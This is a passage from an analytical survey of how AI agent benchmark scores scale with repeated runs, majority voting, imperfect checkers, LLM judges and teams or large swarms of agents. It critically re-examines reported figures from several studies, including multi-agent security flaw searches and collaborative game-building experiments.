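| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
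| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

The agents had no tools on the first two benchmarks, so a new run had no groundwork to repeat and could answer after a few thousand tokens. On the other three, they had to explore files, write code and test it. Ten short runs repeat that groundwork ten times, and they do better than one long run only when the total token budget is large enough for each run to make progress.

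Although the token budgets are equal, the number of tokens used is not. At least 99.5% of runs on HealthBench, and 98.1% on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, ended early because the agent kept repeating the same answer. The single long run therefore left most of its 10 million tokens unused, while nine further runs used theirs. Much of the advantage of multiple runs on these two benchmarks comes from starting again after a run ends early, rather than from using the same tokens better.

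The HealthBench gain also depends on a language model's marks. Scores on this benchmark are continuous, so the researchers counted a conversation as solved if its mark reached the median of 0.38. When they checked a sample of marks against two stronger graders, the marks were too high by more than 0.2 on 17% of submissions and too low by more than 0.2 on 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such balanced errors cancel out. That is true of an average, but pass@10 counts a conversation as solved if just one of its ten marks reaches the threshold. If the errors were independent, ten submissions would have an 84% chance of including at least one mark inflated by more than 0.2. The errors cluster in particular conversations, so the actual chance is lower, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from grading errors. The marks on Humanity's Last Exam are far more reliable. The same grader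 accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers on that benchmark, which could inflate a score over ten attempts by half a point at most.

Newer models gained less from extra runs on all five benchmarks, most clearly on TerminalBench, partly because they solve more tasks in a single run and leave fewer for extra runs to solve. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. This is weak evidence because it covers only 12 tasks, but Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench, which has 86. An evaluator who splits a fixed budget to be fair to older models may therefore understate what the newest ones can do.

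### Restarting after a plateau

Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, argues that evaluators often stop agents too early. His colleagues at METR expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as they allowed more runs, but the scores kept rising. He acknowledges in a footnote that a single run typically levels off with time. But a scaffold could end the run then, start a new one, repeat this many times and submit the highest-scoring result. An outside observer would see one long run that scores as well as the separate runs do.

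If an agent stops improving after two hours, a 20-hour run wastes the last 18. Ten two-hour runs in a row would take the same time, and the best of them would beat the single run's result 91% of the time. Restarting therefore turns a flat curve into the reference line described above. Further gains along that line take much more time, because beating the best of those ten runs with the same odds takes 100 runs, or 200 hours. A reader commenting on Becker's post makes a similar objection, that returns from picking the best of k attempts are logarithmic at best and that methods that scale better are more interesting.

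Splitting one long run into ten shorter ones and keeping the best result depends on the agent being able to see its score as it works, which RE-Bench tasks usually allow. Otherwise, the scaffold can't tell which of the ten results to keep. Each run must also be long enough to complete the work. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours to rebuild the gotree toolkit in MirrorCode, so ten runs of 84 minutes would probably have produced ten incomplete versions.

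Where both conditions hold, the waste can be large. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to train a language model for a given test, but Becker notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. He also cites the benchmark's finding that longer runs tended to have better results, though this may be partly because agents had more reason to continue when a run was going well.

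### Voting without an answer key

A majority vote is the simplest way to choose an answer without an answer key. It works well on questions the agent usually gets right, but it lowers accuracy on questions where the agent usually gives the same wrong answer. In the next example, the agent is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Each question has only one possible wrong answer.

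| Votes | Easier half correct | Harder half correct | Average | At least one vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% | 96.1% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 62.3% | 99.8% |

As the number of votes grows, the average approaches 50%, because the vote gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong. The last column is pass@k, which can mean little when there are few possible answers. An agent that answered by tossing a coin would reach 99.9% after ten attempts.

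Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of voting in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They call a question easy if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, and hard if some wrong answer is more likely. The correct answer can win the vote even if an agent gives it only 34% of the time, provided its errors are spread over many answers. On one fact-checking question they tested, the agent was right 34% of the time but gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, so more votes could only make that wrong answer more likely to win.

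Two extra votes change the result only if the earlier votes are split as evenly as an odd number allows. On the easier questions in the example, such splits are rare and soon become rarer. The step from one vote to three adds 7.2 points on the easier half and takes 4.8 from the harder half. The step from three to five adds 1.9 and takes 3.5. If a share α of the questions is easy, with success rate p₁, and the rest are hard, with success rate p₂, the best number of votes is

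K* = 2 × log[(α/(1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the example, the formula gives 2.8, so three votes are best. The paper states the formula's conditions the wrong way round, so they predict a steady rise here. But direct calculation confirms that the score peaks at three votes, and shows that voting would lower it from the start if fewer than 40% of the questions were easy.

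Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times each. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. GPT-3.5 is old, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for any agent that makes the same mistake repeatedly.

Voting can also stop helping as attempts increase. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a vote or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) picked the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The most common answer is usually clear after 100 attempts, and the rare correct answers that appear later are heavily outvoted.

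### Checkers that make mistakes

Programs can check code and proofs, which is a better way to pick an answer than voting. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so users get the full benefit of any gain in pass@k on formally stated theorems. Software tests are less strict, so wrong code sometimes passes.

Suppose a system keeps trying until a checker accepts an attempt, and the checker accepts all correct attempts but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is

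p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so it sets a ceiling that more compute can't raise. With f = 0.05, the ceiling is 95.2% for a task with p = 0.5, but only 16.8% for a task with p = 0.01. The checker's mistakes lower the ceiling most on hard tasks, which are also the ones that most need repeated attempts. They severely limit the score on the benchmark from the first example, where half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01.

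| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| No limit | 100.0% | 56.0% |

The table also doesn't show wrong submissions. After 100 attempts, the system with the weaker checker submits a wrong solution on 83% of the harder tasks. If a correct solution earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and submitting nothing scores zero, the system does best by stopping after four attempts. Its net score is then 35.7 points per 100 tasks, compared with 12.1 after 100 attempts. A checker that is good enough for ten attempts may therefore be far too weak for a hundred.

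These calculations assume that the checker's errors are independent. If the checker always misses certain errors, scores will be higher than the formula suggests on tasks where it always catches the agent's typical errors, and much lower on tasks where it accepts the same error every time the agent makes it.

### The gap between finding and choosing

The verification gap is the difference between how often a correct answer is among the attempts and how often the system picks one. Li and colleagues measured it on General AgentBench by having five models attempt each task four times. One method picked the answer by majority vote. In another, the agent compared its runs two at a time, keeping the one it judged better, until one remained. The figures below are averages across the five models.

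| Type of task | One run | At least one of four correct | Majority vote of four | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| Reasoning over documents | 38.0% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 42.7% |

Comparing answers in pairs recovered about half of the available gain on search, 64% on coding and 23% on reasoning. On reasoning, some models scored lower than with a single run. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 46.7% with one run to 44.0% when it chose among four, although at least one of the four answers was correct 61.3% of the time.

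The reported majority-vote scores are better, but probably too high. Two votes either agree or tie, so voting between two runs should do no better on average than a single run. Yet the scores rose from one run to two for all five models on both search and coding, which suggests that the handling of ties favoured correct answers.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an outside judge and found that it usually did worse than the models judging their own work. They suggest that a model can assess its own way of reasoning more easily. But their comparison also depends on how strict the judge is. The agent lost credit whenever GPT-5 rejected a correct result, so GPT-5's score was below the agent's even with a single run, where there is nothing to choose. A strict judge can therefore do badly on this measure and still rank four runs well.

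The researchers extended the test to 8 and 16 runs for two of the models, on coding and tool use. More runs kept producing more correct answers, but no method closed the gap. Gains from voting slowed, while gains from pairwise comparison grew faster, although from a lower level. Across three rounds of judging for Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding, each method's results differed by no more than about 1.2 percentage points, so the overall accuracy of the judging was fairly stable.

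### Better ways to choose

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on the usual language-model judge, which reads a run and writes down a whole-number score. Such scores often tie, even when the judge is surer of one run than the other. The new method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns one run a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, the run gets 4.6. Another run with 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 gets 4.9, whereas an ordinary judge would give both runs a 5.

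The method also repeats each judgement and averages the scores on three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. To save effort, it first compares each run with two others, then compares all the runs with the few leaders. With 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

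In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. As an ordinary judge, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and rated the two equal 88 times. With the new method, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. If ties had been settled at random, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so the new method did improve accuracy, but by less than the rise from 12 to 77. Across many pairs of attempts on Terminal-Bench, the new method raised accuracy from about 73% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

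The effect on benchmark scores was modest.

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Average single run | Run chosen by the method | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5, all by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3, by different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method captured 38% of the available gain on Terminal-Bench, solving three more of the 89 tasks, and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. For SWE-Bench Verified, the fairer baseline is the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% alone. Adding the other two models and a judge raised that by 1.4 points, or 7 of 500 tasks. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, choosing among five runs raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 70.2% to 73.3%.

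The judge in both coding tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than the agents it assessed, so a stronger judge might do better. Asking Flash for sixteen judgements instead of one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming early, because repetition averages out random errors but not a bias shared by all the judgements. McFadyen and colleagues report a more hopeful result from a small pilot. A language model chose among agents' submissions, and it recovered much of what agents lose on some benchmarks when their best submission no longer counts automatically.

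Choosing among attempts also takes compute, which reports of pass@k leave out. Judging three criteria eight times each takes 24 judgements per comparison. *LatentSift* (2026) treats this use of compute as the main problem for coding agents. Its selection procedure combines a language model's reading of each patch with existing and newly written tests, without access to the hidden tests that decide the score. It aims to keep the same success rate with fewer tokens.

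Other designs give the judge more information. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the single score with a set of claims about the work. Agents propose checks for each claim, run them and record the evidence, and the system can decline to give a verdict. For web search, where no test can settle which answer is right, *TRACE* (2026) links runs that found the same documents, so evidence from one run can raise or lower the score of another. It then returns one of the existing answers. Some other systems have another agent read all the runs and write a new answer. By combining the runs' findings, this agent can produce a right answer when every run was wrong, but it can also produce a wrong one when one of the runs was right.

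## Small teams of agents compared with one agent

If an agent discovers in one of ten independent runs that a data source is unreliable, it has to discover this again in each of the other nine. Agents in a team can share such findings, divide a large task into parts, and check each other's work before it is final.

Cooperation also has drawbacks. Agents use tokens to write each message and more tokens to read it. An agent that has read forty documents may send a half-page summary, and the agent that receives it can't recover details the summary omits. Agents that work apart can also form conflicting views of the task, so that one builds on a decision another has already reversed.

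### What a message loses

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this loss mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X carries about Y. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could write the same messages to itself and then answer from them exactly as the team would. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M.

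Real agents don't make the best possible use of C. Models overlook or misread parts of a long record, so a team whose members each read a short, well-chosen extract may do better. The inequality also applies only when the single agent already has all the information the team has, so it doesn't show which would gather more information with tools.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. Each system had the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. At 100 tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, a debating team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. At 500 tokens, the single agent led 39.0% to 38.0%. The agents only reasoned about questions and didn't act in an environment, so the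 experiment captures the drawbacks of exchanging messages but not the possible benefit of gathering information in parallel.

### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes four basic arrangements of agents. The table also gives the average number of turns per task, taken from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

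| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A single loop with one record | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel without contact, and a last step joins their outputs | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Agents message one another directly and debate until they settle on an answer | 26.1 |
| Centralized | A lead agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks, then checks and combines the results | 27.7 |
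| Hybrid | An orchestrator leads, and the other agents also message one another | 44.3 |

The independent team's last step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or selecting the best one, which makes the team different from the independent runs behind pass@k. A poor result for the team is therefore not evidence against repeated attempts when there is a good way to choose among them.

Two early studies found that larger teams of agents perform better, but both relied mainly on tasks without an environment to act in, such as mathematics questions and short programs. In those tasks, each agent can see the whole problem, and one agent's mistake doesn't change what the others have to work with. Kim and Liu cite the first study, *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), which reported that performance grows with the number of agents. Its agents answered separately and then voted, so they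 hardly cooperated. In the second study, Qian and colleagues tested agents that did cooperate. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, describe Qian's result as a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens, with diminishing returns beyond moderate team sizes.

### A comparison on tasks that require action

Kim and colleagues tested one agent and all four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require agents to act. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. The limit on total work was also the same, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than a single agent.

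The table shows the average score of one agent and the relative change when a team replaced it.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
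| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These are relative changes. The 80.8% gain was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). On PlanCraft, even the best arrangement, the hybrid, lost 39.1%. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

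The transcripts suggest why the results vary so much. To analyse a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, but its search was too narrow. A centralized team divided the work into three independent parts, with one agent on regulation and news, another on filings and a third on the effects on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent built a stone wall in three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages about a task that barely needed planning.

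The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Each configuration's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

### The 45% threshold

To predict when a team helps, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates each configuration's score from properties such as the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. The part that gives the threshold is

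effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score).

In the equation, the single agent's score is expressed in standard deviations from the average, and the number of agents as a logarithm. The predicted effect of adding agents is zero when the single agent scores 0.17 standard deviations above average (0.040/0.236), which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers the score.

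The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The −0.236 was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all 260 configurations coming from just six benchmarks. They point out that the term for the single agent's score by itself did remain significant. But its coefficient is positive, so it shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, not that teams stop helping.

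A more direct test supports the rule. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicted the effect of teams for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). Luck may have helped, because with only 20 tasks, chance can push a single agent's score above 45% and make it harder for a team to beat, or push it below 45% and make it easier to beat.

A low score for one agent doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. Single agents scored far below 45% on web research and command-line tasks, yet centralized teams did no better on web research and did worse on command-line tasks. For a team to help, there must be room for improvement and the task must be one that agents can divide. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the 45% threshold a "practical selection rule rather than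 a universal scaling principle".

The full equation has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373. This means that when the researchers fit the equation to part of the data and used it to predict the rest, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in the remaining scores. A version with four parameters, based only on model capability, tools and team size, reached 0.360. The other 16 parameters, which include every measure of messages, duplicated work and errors, therefore add very little. One reason is that each of those measures has a single value per arrangement, which the researchers used for all six benchmarks, so the measures contain no more information than the arrangement's name.

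The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best of the five for 87% of the configurations held back from the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a choice based on capability alone. However, it had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks. Scores on a new benchmark were much harder to predict. An earlier version, which Kim and Liu describe, had an R² of 0.513 on four benchmarks, so the fit got worse when the study grew to six.

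### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than counts of wrong answers.

Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often, and centralized teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same rate as single agents. A team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures as a single agent, so seventeen times as many failed tasks would be impossible.

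It makes sense that central checking helps, because an orchestrator can reject a bad result before it reaches the final answer. But error amplification had no significant direct effect on scores in the regression, so the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are poor predictors of how much accuracy an evaluator would gain by adding an orchestrator.

### Larger teams and longer discussions

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the team from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five. Communication grows faster than the team. The researchers' formula for the number of turns,

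turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Doubling the team roughly triples the turns, so under a fixed limit each agent soon has little left for its own work.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, found a similar peak with small open models. In their system, several agents propose answers, a central agent picks one, and all of them see the choice before the next round. Going from two agents to four raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.4% on school mathematics and from 25.3% to 30.5% on competition problems. Accuracy fell slightly with more than four agents. Two or three rounds of discussion worked best, because with more rounds the agents' answers became more alike and early mistakes spread.

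The verification gap limits this system too. Before special training, the central agent picked a correct answer on only 45.5% of the competition problems where the team had found one. Its overall accuracy was 23.7%, which implies that the team had found a correct answer on about 52% of all the problems. Adding agents makes it more likely that the team finds a correct answer, but it also gives the central agent more wrong answers to choose from.

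Wu, Luo and colleagues built LLMA-Mem, a memory system that records past tasks, turns repeated successes into reusable procedures and tracks which agent is good at what. Over long series of coding, research and database tasks, larger teams didn't always do better, and smaller ones could overtake them when the memory helped them reuse what they had learned. Testing teams on separate tasks wouldn't show this advantage.

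Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied software teams from 1 to 32 agents and found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, although total token use kept rising. Token counts alone can't show which team size works best, because they don't measure the quality of the software.

Some tasks require a team. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put groups of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gave them tasks that no single agent had the skills or materials to complete. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 52% of them. Agents failed to share important information, repeated each other's work and lost track of the plan. On average, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success, but this figure counts every action in a failed task as useless. In successful tasks, about 62% of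 the actions contributed.

### When more agents disagree

The clearest fall in accuracy comes from a game in which no agent sees the whole problem. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag. In the main version, the agents exchanged messages in pairs and remembered at most eight. The score was the average share of agents that named the right country at the end. According to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, the score peaked at 16 agents, flattened at 32 and fell at 64 and 128. Pavlova had expected it to level off rather than fall, Engelland (2026) reports in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*.

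Larger groups of agents agreed on the wrong country less often but split into camps more often. In one example with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag is red and white, so a piece of the French flag without blue could come from either flag.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 29% of the pieces point clearly to the right country, 16% point clearly to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous.

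| Agents | At least one has clear evidence for the right country | At least one has clear evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Agents with clear evidence mostly keep their view and go on persuading the undecided ones. A large group almost always contains both kinds, so it rarely reaches full agreement. This explains the camps, but Pavlova and Tanaka's model reproduces the fall in accuracy only if the undecided agents also accept one answer more readily than the other.

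If 60% of the agents settle on France and 40% on Peru, the score in this game is 60%, but a team that answered by majority vote would still answer France. The fall in score after 16 agents therefore doesn't show that larger teams would give a wrong answer more often.

When all agents could see one another's guesses, prompts that told them to pay more attention to those guesses raised the share of correct agents from 54% to 81%. In the pairwise version, the strongest prompts of this kind did worse than moderate ones because they helped mistakes spread.

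### Why copies of one model add little

Copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions. The agent from the voting example is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. If one copy gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so a second copy is more likely to get it wrong too, even if the two answer separately. The correlation between their results is about 0.27.

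Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to convert a correlation ρ into an effective team size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

When the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.27, thirty copies are equivalent to about 3.4 agents with unrelated errors. Adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/0.27, or about 3.7.

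Discussion makes the copies' answers even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 30 copies of a small Qwen model difficult mathematics problems. When each copy reconsidered its own answer, the group's answers were as varied as if they were split evenly among about six different ones. After a debate, that number was 1.8 on the mathematics problems and close to 1 on a hard multiple-choice test.

To test whether debate reduced variety by leading the agents to the right answer, the researchers compared it with a control in which each agent saw only its own previous answer. The control raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and accuracy after debate was always within 3 points of the control's. Most of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from giving each agent a chance to reconsider its answer.

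Adding agents that run on different models can raise a team's score more than adding copies of the same agent. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, mixed three small open models and gave the agents different personas. With voting, two such agents averaged 67.7% across seven benchmarks, while 16 identical agents averaged 65.3%. Scores levelled off at about four agents for teams of identical agents and at about eight for mixed teams. But the 65.3% is an average over teams of each model, including the weakest, so some of the mixed team's advantage may come from having a stronger model.

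Kim and colleagues' results for mixed teams on web research support the same conclusion. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model. Decentralized ones scored 2.0 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. In the flag game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on single pieces of a flag but made different mistakes. Mixing models looks most promising under those conditions, and much less so when one model is clearly better.

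Message format may also limit how large a team can usefully be. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that free-text debate is most efficient with a single agent, however different the agents' errors are. With the best of its three formats, the most efficient team has between five and ten agents.

### Is equal compute the right comparison?

An equal-compute test shows whether one agent or several score higher with the same total compute. But evaluators often want to know how high a system can score, and in practice adding agents usually adds compute.

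Even in Kim and colleagues' study, teams and single agents seem to have had the same compute limit but not to have used the same amount. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while evaluators now allow millions or even billions of tokens for long tasks. Four agents that share 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each, which leaves few for the work itself once they have read the task and reported back. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among ten independent runs on TerminalBench helped only above 5 million tokens. Teams may likewise need a large budget before they help, and a test with 4,800 tokens can't rule that out.

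With a large token budget, a single agent may stop with most of its tokens unused, as happened on HealthBench. Adding agents is then one way to turn more compute into a higher score. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's argument that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from extra compute. The extra compute makes a comparison of designs unfair, but it can be included when estimating what a well-funded user could achieve.

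The team should still have to beat simpler uses of the same compute, such as one longer run, or several independent runs with a way to choose among their outputs without the answer key. Kim and colleagues' independent teams don't provide the second comparison, because nothing chose among their outputs. If a team beats both at a budget where a single agent has stopped improving, the extra score comes from cooperation and not just from more tokens.

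## Large groups of agents on large tasks

Some projects, such as building a whole database engine or searching fifteen pieces of software for security flaws, have too many parts for one agent to hold in its context window. Developers now give such projects to dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents, which work together for hours or days. These groups have produced impressive results, but few experiments show how much a smaller group, or one agent, would have achieved with the same compute.

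### How a large group divides its work

One design is a tree of planners and workers. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, uses it for large software projects. Planner agents repeatedly split a goal into smaller tasks, and worker agents carry them out. Planners never write code, so low-level detail doesn't fill their context windows. Each worker can use its whole context window for one narrow task. Lin suspects that this more efficient use of context helps more than working in parallel.

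Other groups have no fixed chain of command. In the experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a forum that all the agents read. Groups that wrote software also shared a repository, where a project's code is stored. To change the code, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone has to merge into the main version. If two agents have changed the same lines, their requests conflict.

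OpenAI also imposes little structure on its agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems there, explained the approach in an interview, Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. In the Chinese translation, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, Brown says that any agent can message another at any time and the message goes straight into the other agent's context. OpenAI gave the agents some guidance on how to communicate, but they formed their own hierarchies, with some acting much like middle managers.

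Large groups also need a way to catch mistakes before other agents build on them. Cursor uses several kinds of reviewer. Some read a worker's full transcript, some see only its output or only the codebase, and some run on a different model. Lin reports that no single kind catches everything, but reviewers with different views catch different errors. Anthropic had agents review one another's findings and gave the final decision to an arbiter agent outside the group.

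### Searching for flaws in parallel

A search for security flaws is easy to divide because agents can look at different parts of the code, and one that misses a flaw doesn't damage the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects, and an arbiter decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each searching an assigned section of code.

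The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview. The last row is approximate because the independent agents had to look in the core code, while roughly half of the group's finds were outside it.

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens written | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Group of 45, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group of 45, core code only | About 133 | Up to 27 million | At least 4.9 |

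Over all the code, the group found about three times as many flaws per token. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the core code. The group's rate there is somewhat higher even when the calculation includes all its tokens, including those spent outside the core code, but 21 flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. Testing whether it did would require a third condition, in which independent agents could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

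The independent agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which the group also found, so their search would have added nine flaws to the group's list of 266. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found.

The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate per token, so doubling the token budget roughly doubled the number found. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, each doubling of the budget added the same gain. The results differ because a larger budget let the group cover more code, whereas on a fixed set of hacking tasks the extra tokens go increasingly to the hardest ones.

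The rate has to fall eventually, since the projects contain a limited number of flaws. The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the detectable flaws in the core code, there were roughly 233 in total, 100 of which it had not yet found. The true total is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy flaws first.

A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, so a good forum and an arbiter didn't make up for the weaker model.

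### When the agents' work has to fit together

Agents that build one product depend on one another far more. In Anthropic's second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Anthropic tested five models and three prompts for organising the agents. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference.

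The agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent groups opened 876 and 980 requests, respectively, and left most of them unmerged. The agents abandoned many that conflicted with other changes.

Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured the overlap between agents as code sharing, the proportion of the files an agent works on that other agents wrote. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial code sharing.

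All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had confusing interfaces, and were very hard to learn. The share of merged requests measures how well the agents' changes fit together, so a group can score highly and still build a bad game. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which more agents of the same kind wouldn't fix.

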